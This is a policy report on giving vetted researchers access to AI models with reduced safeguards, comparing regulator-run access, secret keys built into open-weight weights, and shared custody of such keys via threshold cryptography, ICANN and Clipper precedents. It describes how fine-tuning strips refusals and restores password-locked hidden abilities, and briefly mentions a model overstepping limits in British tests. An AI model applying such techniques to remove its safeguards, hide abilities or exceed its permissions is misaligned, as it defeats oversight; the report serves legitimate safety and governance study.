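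The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will interpret them. Outside researchers can't use this power themselves. They may persuade the Commission to look at a model, or join the scientific panel, but they have no right to apply for access to study their own questions.

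### Applying the same procedure to safeguards

If the EU extended the Article 40 procedure to reduced-safeguard versions, a university virologist would apply to a regulator instead of to Anthropic or OpenAI. If the regulator approved her, the company would have to provide the version on the regulator's terms and couldn't withdraw access just because its business plans changed.

The criteria would be in published law, so a company could not change them by updating a web page. If the regulator rejected her, she would get reasons and could seek a review. The arrangement would also reduce the conflict of interest at a company that develops its own drugs. The company would receive a summary of her project rather than her full application. The summary would be public, though, which might bother a researcher with rivals.

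A scheme copied from Article 40 would also reject many of the people whom the companies now turn away. An independent researcher would fail at the first step because she has no research organisation to vouch for her, whereas Anthropic at least gives her its lowest tier. The rule on commercial interests would exclude almost every penetration-testing firm. The scheme would therefore suit academics and evaluators, but security firms would need a licence with different criteria, perhaps closer to the American one for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

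The procedure is also too slow for AI. Anthropic aims to decide on defensive cyber access in two days. Eighty working days is most of the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so a researcher might get permission to study a model just as its successor came out. A regulator could avoid this by approving a researcher for a type of work for a year or two, with new models covered as they are released, instead of approving one project at one company.

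The security checks would need to change as well. Article 40's checks mainly protect personal data and trade secrets from careless or dishonest researchers. They would do little to stop a model from overstepping when an honest researcher uses it, as happened in the British tests in July. But the secure environments that regulators can already require for sensitive data would be a good starting point for an independently run facility where researchers could use models.

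A European regulator would have a stronger mandate than a company, because Europeans elect the Parliament that helps make its rules. But that mandate would not cover everyone who uses the models. Researchers from outside the EU can apply under Article 40, but only to study risks within the EU. If the new scheme kept that condition, a laboratory in Malawi could get help with a question about Europe's health but not with an outbreak at home.

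The company would still set the default, and the biology teacher would still have no form of access to apply for. The company might relax a rule in response to published research. The Commission can put more pressure on developers under the AI Act, but it evaluates models to find those that are too dangerous, so its evaluations are more likely to lead to stricter safeguards than to help the teacher.

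## Secret keys built into open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic can enforce their decisions about access because they run their models on their own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody checks who is running it. Secret keys are meant to bring vetted access to such models. The developer publishes the same weights for everyone, and approved users also get a key that makes the model do more.

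As with any vetted access to an open-weight model, this works only if the lock holds against people who don't have the key.

### How well the locks hold

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a precise meaning to "hold". Suppose someone has a copy of the model and some examples of the behaviour they want from it. They train the model on the examples in a series of small updates, called steps. After each step they measure the loss, a number that falls as the model's answers get closer to the examples. The model's resistance is the number of steps it takes for the average loss to reach a chosen target ε:

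τ(ε) = the smallest t for which the average loss after t steps ≤ ε

If training never reaches the target, τ is infinite. Its value depends on the examples and the training method, so a safeguard that resists one attacker for a long time may fail quickly against another.

Tampering can easily remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues found that papers on new safeguards often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test them, the best safeguards last only several hundred training steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models, including some with extra defences against tampering, and none kept its refusals. Most had no more than 8 billion parameters, but the few larger models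 tested did no better.

Removing dangerous material from the training data works much better than methods applied after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a result in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant as those methods did. The models in *Deep Ignorance* appeared to withstand more fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. But a model that never learned about a pathogen can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or paper. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole scientific fields but not for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

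Even a few thousand fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples could be harder, but nobody yet knows how much that would slow an attacker.

These results pose a problem for adding a key. Filtering the training data is a lasting safeguard because the model doesn't learn the ability, so a key would have nothing to unlock. If the model is instead trained to refuse, a key can lift the refusal, but so can fine-tuning. A useful lock would have to make an ability available to people with the key and, for practical purposes, absent for everyone else.

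### Keys placed in the prompt

The simplest kind of key is a password that the user includes with each request. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide some abilities unless the request included a password. They did this to learn whether an auditor could find abilities that a model was hiding, not to control access.

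They started with a capable model and a much weaker one. From these they built a set of training examples with two halves:

- question → the weak model's answer
- password + question + password → the strong model's answer

They then trained the capable model on both halves. It solved programming problems well when given the password and otherwise imitated the weak model's poor attempts. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion.

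A little further training restored the hidden abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a few good examples were often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including abilities the team had locked with a different password. This was encouraging for auditors looking for hidden abilities, but it means that a password gives weak protection to a model whose weights anyone can download.

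The lock fails because the model keeps the ability and only learns when to use it. A little more training is enough to make the model use it without the password, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the password or even know one exists.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to control access with a secret key, so that a licensed doctor could get full answers to medical questions that the model would refuse to answer for the public. The key is a string of ten tokens (words or fragments of words) chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. It goes in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ such keys, far too many for anyone to find the right one by guessing.

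The team trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a restricted question with the key, the preferred answer was the detailed one and the rejected answer was a refusal. Without the key, these were the other way round. For ordinary questions, the model always learned to prefer the helpful answer. The loss for each pair was:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

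Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The full training loss is the sum of the losses for restricted and ordinary questions.

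In the medical test, the version based on Llama 3 answered every question it should have answered, and 99.7% of the answers it gave were ones it was supposed to give. It also refused every time it was given a wrong key of 5, 10 or 20 tokens. But guessing was the only attack the team tested. SudoLM's key, like a password, is a piece of text that the model has learned to recognise, and the team did not try further training, which had already defeated the password locks.

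SudoLM would make more sense on a company's own servers, where users can't retrain the model. Even there, Liu and colleagues warn that a leaked key could give unauthorised people access. Their design has only two levels of access and one fixed key, which everyone with approval shares.

### A key that rearranges the model

In June 2026, a team mostly from McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, described Tiered Language Models, in which the key is a list of weights to swap rather than part of the prompt (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*). Anyone can download the weights and run them in their published order. A user with the key first moves about 5% of them to different places, which gives the model extra abilities.

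A toy model with two layers shows why the order matters. Each layer contains one neuron, which adds something to the number x that passes through it:

- Neuron A adds 3 × max(0, x − 2).
- Neuron B adds max(0, x).

In the published order, A comes first. If the input is 2, A adds nothing and B adds 2, so the output is 4. The key contains a single instruction, to swap A and B, which leaves the weights inside each neuron unchanged. B now goes first and adds 2, which makes 4. A then adds 3 × (4 − 2) = 6, so the output is 10.

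Suppose the developer changes the 3 in neuron A to a 5. With the key, the output rises from 10 to 14. Without the key, it is still 4, because neuron A contributes nothing when the input is 2. For this input, the change therefore affects the keyed model but not the public one. But for an input of 3, the public output would rise from 12 to 16. Training has to keep such side effects small across all the text the public model might process.

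In the real models, each swap exchanges parts of two different layers. These parts are either single neurons, as in the toy model, or attention heads, which determine which earlier words matter for the next one. A developer can't add a key to a finished model this way, because the rearrangement ruins it. The team confirmed this by shuffling parts of Qwen-3-8B, an existing open-weight model. The model has to be trained in both arrangements from the start.

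**Stage 1: general training.** Both arrangements learn to predict the next token of ordinary public text. The loss, ℓ, is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. From the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, the training program works out how to adjust each weight. It treats the two groups of weights differently:

- the 5% that the key moves: ∇ℓ(keyed)
- the other 95%: ½ ∇ℓ(public) + ½ ∇ℓ(keyed)

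The public arrangement includes the movable 5% of the weights but has no influence on how training adjusts them, so it has to rely on the other 95% to predict well. This makes it less sensitive to the developer's later changes to the movable weights.

**Stage 2: private training.** The developer freezes the 95% and trains only the movable weights, in their keyed arrangement, on the restricted material. The loss has two parts:

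loss = ℓ(keyed model, private data) + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

The first part falls as the keyed model learns the private data. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, and rises if the public model's predictions on public text move away from those it made after stage 1. In the toy example, it would penalise the jump from 12 to 16. The team set β, the weight on the second part, to 0.1.

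### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues trained two models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, on English web text. Both are tiny by current standards and could not do anything dangerous, so the team used harmless abilities as substitutes for dangerous ones.

They taught Spanish to the keyed arrangement of the larger model. It improved steadily and kept its English, while the public arrangement got no better at Spanish. They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. Its win rate on a standard test, judged by another model, rose from about 50% to more than 85% with the key but fell to about 15% without it.

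The clearest test used the smaller model and 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The model recalled all of them perfectly with the key and none without it.

The team then tried to get at these facts without the full key. In one test, they simulated an attacker who had half of the biographies and trained the public arrangement on that half. It learned those biographies but got nothing right about the others, doing no better than a model that had never seen any of them, so the hidden facts had not leaked. In another test, they applied random portions of the key. Recall stayed close to zero until they applied more than 90% of it.

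Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation. The team found that they could train the keyed arrangement on only one step in 20, which added about 5%. The public model also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model of the same size. Together these figures imply that a public model of equal quality would take roughly 11% more computation, which a large developer could probably afford if the lock worked.

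The method also allows several levels of access. The team built a small model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights. The first key unlocked German, the first and second together added Turkish, and all three added Spanish. Teaching the model a new language did not erase the earlier ones. A developer could use these tiers much as Anthropic does for cybersecurity, where each higher tier includes the work that the lower ones allow.

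### What the tests leave open

The team acknowledges that it has not shown that the method works in large models, where the two arrangements might interfere with each other in new ways. It tried only three kinds of attack and offers no mathematical proof of security. The test with partial keys does not prove security either, because it used random portions of the key, while a determined attacker would search methodically. Private training also leaves statistical traces in the weights that imperfectly indicate which ones the key moves. The traces don't reveal where those weights should go, but they could make a search easier.

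The choice of facts also made the test easier for the lock to pass. Knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone work out another's, so an attacker with half the biographies had no way to infer the rest. Real skills are more connected. Someone who learns to find one type of software flaw is better prepared to find others, and Greenblatt and colleagues saw hidden skills return together. El Feghali and colleagues didn't run their attacks on Spanish or on following instructions, which would have been a harder test. To pass it, the public model would have to learn the locked skill no faster than a model that had never contained it.

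A more cautious developer could leave the restricted weights out of the published file. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a model so that sensitive knowledge collects in separate modules that can be switched on or off. The developer could publish the model without a module and give the module only to approved users. An attacker then couldn't extract the module from the published file. A Tiered Language Model, by contrast, gives everyone the locked ability and relies on nobody finding the right arrangement. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding weights undermines the purpose of open release, since outside researchers can't study the missing weights. They also point out that their key is far smaller and easier to distribute than the withheld weights.

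Neither approach is ready for a leading model. Anthropic, whose researchers contributed to the modular method, has not tested it at that scale or used it in Claude. The company also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. That would also be a problem for keys, because a good programmer already knows much of what a hacker needs to know.

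### Refusals are harder to lock than abilities

Tiered Language Models lock abilities, but the legitimacy objection is about refusals. Without the key, the 650-million-parameter model is unable to write Spanish, rather than trained to refuse. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues that controlling what a model can do should be a goal of its own. The distinction is useful here because a developer who makes a model refuse is trying to stop users from using an ability they already have on their own computers, while users whose model lacks the ability can try to add it with their own data.

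No published design meets all the conditions for a key that lifts a model's refusals. One condition is that the refusals must survive fine-tuning by people without the key, even though the public model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. None of the 21 models in *TamperBench* solved this problem of tamper resistance, and adding a key does not help solve it.

The key would also have to be selective. A security firm's key should lift refusals about software exploits but not those about nerve agents. SudoLM comes closest, since its developer can choose which subject to restrict. But it has only one key, and nobody has shown that its refusals persist after further training.

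Finally, outsiders with full access to the weights would have to test the lock. Casper and colleagues found a gap between designers' results and outsiders' results, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own tests.

A developer could avoid the first condition by hiding the detailed knowledge behind a key and training the public model to say politely that it can't help. Fine-tuning would then remove the message but not supply the knowledge. This might work for the methods of a specialised branch of virology, but not for a refusal to criticise a political party or discuss a disputed moral question. Those tasks require little more than ordinary language and general knowledge, which a developer can't hide without ruining the model. The method is therefore most promising for dangerous technical subjects, where most people accept some restriction, and least suited to political refusals,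 where the case against the developer's authority is strongest.

### Two designs that need a server

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) controls which features a model refuses to provide, but only if the model stays with its provider. It is meant to let a company offer basic features free and charge extra for mathematics or programming. Each restricted feature has an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained to make the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the provider attaches the adapters for the features the customer has not paid for.

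At first, combining several adapters made the model refuse everything, sometimes by repeating "sorry". The team fixed this by capping the combined strength at that of the strongest single adapter. In their tests, the model then refused every request for a locked feature and lost less than 7% of its performance on unlocked features. Clever prompts got around the lock in fewer than 5% of attempts.

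He and colleagues avoid passwords because customers can share them. Instead, the provider identifies the customer, as OpenAI does with its Daybreak accounts. They accept that a person with the weights could restore locked features by fine-tuning, and their design doesn't address this. The lock would be even weaker on published weights, because a user could run the model without the adapters.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) presents a method that scrambles a model's internal signals just before it chooses each word. A correct key reverses the scrambling, and without one the user gets only a notice that the request is blocked. Khan made separate keys for general questions, programming and mathematics, and tested them on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each key unlocked its own subject for more than 90% of prompts and the other subjects for no more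 than 10%. The models ran about 40% slower with this method.

K-OTG assumes that users can't remove the scrambling step and that a trusted service manages the keys. Both assumptions are reasonable for a hosted model, but a person who runs the model on their own machine controls the software around it and can leave the step out.

| Design | What unlocks it | What it locks | If users hold the weights |
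|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | A password in the prompt | Abilities, by imitating a weaker model | Modest further training restores the abilities |
| SudoLM | Ten random tokens in the system prompt | Answers on chosen subjects, by refusing | Not tested, but it shares the weakness of password locks |
| Tiered Language Models | A list of weights to swap | Abilities that the public arrangement lacks | Withstood three attacks on small models; no proof of security |
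| Locket | The customer's account | Features, by refusing | Outside the design |
| K-OTG | A key for each subject, which a service checks | All useful output | Users can remove the lock |

Only Tiered Language Models offer some evidence of a lock that works on published weights. The rest of this comparison assumes that someone makes the method work at full scale, because the key would still have several problems even if the lock were perfect.

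### A key works for whoever has it

A key doesn't identify the person using it. When someone signs in to Daybreak, OpenAI can check that the account belongs to a person it approved, but a model running on a laptop can't make this check. If a researcher gives her key to a colleague, or a thief copies it from her computer, the key will work for them too.

The key would be easy to copy. For the 650-million-parameter model, it takes up about 13 kilobytes, and El Feghali and colleagues calculate that a key for a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 266 kilobytes, less than many photographs. They present the small size as an advantage because a developer can easily send the key to approved users, but an approved user can just as easily send it to others.

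A leak would also be hard to trace. Everyone in the same tier needs the same rearrangement, so a developer that finds the key on a public forum can't tell which laboratory it came from. The developer could encrypt a separate copy for each laboratory, but every copy would decrypt to the same key.

After the reported leak of Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic could investigate because the model was on servers with records of who had connected, and it could close any account involved. If the people involved had instead posted a key to an open-weight model, everyone who had downloaded that model could have unlocked it within minutes.

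### Nobody sees how approved users use it

Anthropic can review most Mythos users' recent prompts and answers for signs of an attack. A developer who builds a secret key into an open-weight model can't see what users do with the unlocked model, because they run it privately.

Some users would benefit from this lack of oversight. A tester whose client has an unrepaired flaw could keep the details to herself, and a biotech firm wouldn't have to show its unpublished work to an AI company that also develops drugs. But the same lack of oversight would protect a criminal. The developer would have to rely almost entirely on checking people before giving them the key, and the companies' experience suggests that such checks can be unreliable.

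Accidents like those in the British tests in July would also be harder to catch. A two-person firm running an unlocked model on its own computer might have nobody monitoring it, and the developer couldn't stop the model remotely.

### A copied key cannot be recalled

A developer cannot cancel a stolen key to a Tiered Language Model the way a company cancels a stolen password, because the key depends on how the developer trained the weights. To change the key, the developer would have to train the model again and publish a new version. The old key would still unlock every copy of the old version, and Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

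The developer therefore can't revoke one user's access, which benefits honest users. The people who lost Daybreak Blue in August through OpenAI's mistake would have kept their access if they had held a key, and no government could have shut it off in 90 minutes, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5. But a developer that can't correct a bad approval has good reason to approve fewer people. An independent researcher who can get Anthropic's lowest tier in two days might never get a permanent key.

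Special hardware could restore some of a developer's control. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt a model's weights and keep the decryption keys inside the processors that run it, so that the model works only after someone authorises it. Nobody has demonstrated this for a leading model. A related approach, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters. Such controls would let a developer revoke access, but Casper and colleagues note that a model users can't run independently isn't open-weight in the usual sense.

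### The developer decides what the key opens

The developer of a Tiered Language Model determines what the key unlocks by choosing the private data for the second stage of training. In SudoLM, the "model owner" defines the restricted knowledge. Liu and colleagues chose medicine for their test, so a patient without a doctor's key would be refused an answer about a prescription drug. Many patients would object to that rule, and giving keys to more doctors would not address their objection.

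After the release, whoever holds the key decides who else gets it, but they can't change what it unlocks. Suppose a developer gives the key for a virology tier to a health ministry. The ministry could approve a laboratory in Malawi that a company might have turned down. It couldn't remove a dangerous technique that the developer had included in the tier, add one that vaccine researchers needed, or move an ordinary classroom topic into the public version. Dividing the key among several custodians would change who has to agree before anyone can use it, but the custodians couldn't change what it unlocks either.

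People who want a say in what goes into each tier would need it before training begins. They would need to know which subjects the developer plans to restrict and which data it will use for each tier, and they would need some power to change the plan. None of the designs provides for this. The process would also have to be repeated for each new model, because a developer can correct a mistake in the tiers only in the next release.

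## Dividing a key among several custodians

The developer of a keyed model decides what the key unlocks, but someone else could decide who gets it. If a single custodian (a person or body that holds a key or a share of one) has the whole key, it becomes the only gatekeeper, whether it is a company or a ministry. A threshold scheme can avoid this by splitting the key among n custodians so that any t of them can use it together but fewer cannot. With five custodians and a threshold of three, a developer with one share would have to persuade two others before it could approve a laboratory's access.

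How much power this spreads depends on who the custodians are and on what the developer can still do without them.

### Splitting a secret into shares

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key, based on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. It works better than cutting the key into five pieces, because losing one piece would make the key unusable and each stolen piece would make the rest easier to guess.

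Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and writes a formula:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 16. Each custodian gets the value of f at their own position:

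| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3x + 2x² | 10 | 19 | 32 | 49 | 70 |
| Share (remainder) | 10 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 2 |

The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody. The first three custodians can recover it by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1:

3(10) − 3(2) + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5

These multipliers work for any formula of this shape because they cancel everything except the secret. The x terms add up to 3(1) − 3(2) + 3 = 0 and the x² terms to 3(1) − 3(4) + 9 = 0. Another group of three would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

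Suppose that only the first two custodians conspire. They know that the secret is 24 plus the third share, modulo 17. If the third share is 15, the secret is 5, and if it is 14, the secret is 4. Because the dealer chose the other numbers at random, all 17 values of the third share are equally likely, and so are all 17 secrets. The conspirators know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and more computing power wouldn't help them. A real scheme works the same way with a far larger number in place of 17.

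This is a mathematical guarantee, unlike the finding by El Feghali and colleagues that random portions of their key recalled almost nothing until they applied more than 90% of it. To divide such a key among custodians, a developer could encrypt the list of weights to swap and use Shamir's method to split the short password that decrypts it.

Custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret. If they add 4x + x² to the formula, the secret is still 5 but the shares become 15, 14, 2, 13 and 13. Once everyone has deleted the old shares, a thief who stole two last year can't combine them with one stolen today. But replacing the shares doesn't help if someone has already rebuilt the key.

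### Rebuilding the key or signing together

Whoever combines the custodians' shares learns the whole key and can copy it. A threshold signature avoids this. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with a matching public key. In the threshold version, each custodian uses their share to compute part of a signature on a particular message, such as permission for one laboratory to use a virology tier until the end of June. Software combines three parts into a valid signature. The private key never exists in one place, and three custodians must agree again to sign the next permission.

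For this to work, something must check the signature before lifting the safeguards. That could be a company's server for a hosted model, or perhaps a specially built chip for a model that users run themselves. But a signature can't replace the list of swaps that unlocks a Tiered Language Model on an ordinary laptop, and approved users can copy that list.

Suppose that 200 laboratories have the list and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%, no matter how many custodians had to approve each laboratory. Shared custody therefore suits hosted models much better than open-weight ones, even though open-weight models are the reason for building a key into the weights.

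### How many custodians should have to agree

A low threshold makes it easier for a few dishonest custodians to capture the key, while a high one makes deadlock more likely because too few custodians are available. If each custodian is corrupt with probability p and absent with probability q, all independently, the chances for a t-of-n scheme are:

capture = the sum, for k from t to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

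deadlock = the sum, for k from n − t + 1 to n, of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With five custodians, p at 5% and q at 10%, the results are:

| Custodians who must agree | Capture | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A single custodian would have a 5% chance of capture and a 10% chance of deadlock, so requiring three of five to agree is much better on both counts. Requiring all five makes capture negligible, but the group would be unable to approve anyone about 40% of the time. A custodian who refuses on principle has the same effect as an absent one, so a panel with both a weapons expert and a campaigner for open science may be deadlocked more often than the table suggests.

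The assumption of independence is the weak point. If all five custodians work in one country, a single court order or ministerial letter could reach all of them. If an AI company funds three of them, each may hesitate to oppose it, even if they never coordinate. Suppose that, in addition to the separate risks, there is a 2% chance that a shared pressure captures all five at once. The chance that at least three are captured then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Raising the threshold from three to five barely helps, because the 2% chance of losing all five remains.

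Choosing custodians with ties to different governments, funders and professions would do more to prevent capture than adding a sixth or seventh custodian from the same circle. But a more varied group will probably disagree more often about which uses are acceptable.

### The key at the root of the internet

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has shared control of the root key for the Domain Name System since 2010. The system turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that the address is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads up to this single key. Anyone who stole it could help send people to false websites that passed the check.

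IANA, the ICANN unit that manages the DNS root zone, keeps the root key inside special devices at two secure American sites under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Each site has seven "crypto officers", who each hold the physical key to a deposit box there containing a smart card. Staff need three of the seven cards to switch on a device, and three officers must stay for as long as it is on. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the security must come from the boxes, the building and the people watching.

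Another seven people hold shares of a storage key that protects the backups. Five of them would have to cooperate to recover the root key if the devices failed. This threshold can be higher than the one for routine work, which must happen several times a year, because such a failure may never happen.

None of these 21 people is allowed to have ties to ICANN, its operating affiliate PTI, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root records. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name. They come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, China and Sri Lanka. Members of the technical community volunteer for vacancies. The group is much more varied than one government could supply, though both sites are still under American law.

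About a dozen people must attend a key ceremony, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. They include an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records any departure from it, two people who open the safes, and an outside auditor. ICANN tries to have a fourth officer there in case one of the three required officers can't take part. Reporters and members of the public can also attend.

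IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) shows what the public can check after a key ceremony. ICANN broadcast the ceremony, held in Virginia on 12 November, and published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the computer's logs and a copy of its operating system. An expert who suspects a trick can examine all of these records.

The officers have less power than the arrangement suggests. They don't decide which names belong on the internet, and the policy allows the key to sign only a narrow set of records. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer says part of the job is to watch that staff follow the procedures.

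ICANN can also manage without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) says that if they are unavailable and time runs short, staff should drill open the deposit boxes and film themselves doing it. If the sites are unavailable too, staff can create a temporary new root key elsewhere.

The pandemic tested the arrangement in April 2020, when the officers couldn't travel. Myasoedov (2020), replying on a public mailing list, warned that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN went ahead with its board's approval. According to ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), four officers handed over their credentials, and different members of ICANN's staff looked after them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that seven people carried out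 the ceremony in person while the officers followed remotely. The ceremony produced nine months' worth of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

This was probably the right decision, since letting the signatures expire could have disrupted much of the internet. The episode also showed that the absences in the deadlock calculation aren't independent, because one virus kept all the officers at home. ICANN had a way to use the key without the custodians, so they couldn't have stopped it from doing so, but they and everyone else could see what it did.

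Visibility is a check on ICANN because computers all over the world verify the root signatures against a public key they already hold. They wouldn't accept a new root key that ICANN made secretly. Even a planned replacement takes a long time. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that ICANN introduced the current key in January 2025 and began signing with it only in October 2026.

Custodians of an AI key could borrow the published script, the outside auditor and the ban on ties to the operator. But a ceremony every three months would be far too slow for approving individual researchers, and judging whether a virologist's project is safe is harder than following a script. The public record would also have to omit some approved users' names for security.

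### Clipper and its two government custodians

In April 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them during a lawful wiretap. The government kept the means of decrypting the calls in "escrow". In ordinary escrow, a third party is legally bound to hold something under terms that everyone involved can see, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

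Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which its makers split into two parts. For a four-bit key of 1011, the parts might be 0110 and 1101. Comparing them digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, gives back 1011. Either part alone is a random string, so this is a threshold scheme in which both custodians must supply their parts to recover the key.

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury as the custodians. An agency that wanted to decrypt a call had to send both of them a written request naming the legal authority for the wiretap, and a government lawyer had to confirm that the authority was valid. The custodians then released their parts of the key.

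In *Key Escrowing Today*, Denning and Smid describe precautions against dishonest staff. Officers from both custodians brought disks to the investigators and loaded them into a special device, so nobody had to see the key. When the wiretap authorisation ended, the investigators had to erase the key and send confirmation to both custodians. People who programmed the chips couldn't hold the key parts, and the custodians couldn't operate the decrypting device. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so neither was neutral, but the separation of duties was better than in many secure systems.

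Both custodians belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, the first intended user, so neither was independent of the government that wanted to listen. If a president had put pressure on both Commerce and the Treasury, splitting the keys between them would have done little to protect callers.

NIST reported in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group, had collected three-quarters of these comments, so they were not a survey of public opinion. Some people argued that the government could not serve as an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that this was a policy question and that the technical benefits didn't depend on who the agents were. That is true of the chip's encryption, but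 the benefit of splitting a key depends almost entirely on who holds the parts.

By June 1994 a government working group was looking for alternative escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, according to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994). Other designs gave users more control than Clipper, whose users could not choose their escrow agents or change their encryption keys. In one design in *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*, users or their employers would pick commercial agents from an approved group and could change their keys.

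A user could also get around the scheme without corrupting or robbing either custodian. With every message, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed for decryption and a 16-bit code meant to prove the block was genuine. The researcher Matt Blaze, working with a prototype card that used a related chip, showed that a computer could try false blocks until it found one that passed, which took about 42 minutes. Investigators then couldn't have read the message even with both parts of the key. Denning and Smid thought the attack impractical for live phone calls and expected later cards to block it. Fine-tuning could similarly defeat an AI model's lock without compromising any custodian.

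Clipper failed commercially. The government was the only major customer for AT&T's Clipper phone device and left most of the units it bought unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considers the proposal to have been dead by 1996. Price and worries about exports also hurt Clipper, so its failure doesn't prove that better custodians would have saved it.

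### The case against keeping keys in escrow

In 2015 officials in the United States and Britain were again asking for a way into encrypted messages. Fifteen cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats*. They wrote that good systems delete encryption keys soon after use, while escrow requires someone to keep the means of decryption. Building in access for investigators also makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. A store of keys attracts the most capable thieves, because one break-in could expose everyone whose messages the keys can decrypt. They also asked what would happen when other governments demanded the same access.

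The first point matters less for AI, because a key that lifts safeguards doesn't decrypt anyone's private messages. The others apply fairly directly. Every extra mechanism for unlocking a model adds a way for things to go wrong, and the key to a leading model's knowledge of pathogens would interest foreign intelligence services. Dividing the key makes theft harder, since a thief would need three shares instead of a single key, but it doesn't protect copies held by approved users. And if an American and a British body held shares, Chinese and EU officials could reasonably ask why they had none. Giving them shares would make the custodians more independent of one another but make deadlock more likely.

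Clipper's custodians were supposed to protect callers from investigators, whereas an AI key's custodians would protect the public from the person asking for access. Refusing an investigator's request would have kept a conversation private, but refusing a request for an AI key might either stop an attacker or delay a vaccine.

### Shared control over AI

The most developed idea for shared technical control of AI applies to the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting a second processor beside an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to check that the chip's work complies with agreed rules. Cryptographically signed updates could later change the rules. If each update needed signatures from several governments, no government could loosen or tighten the rules alone.

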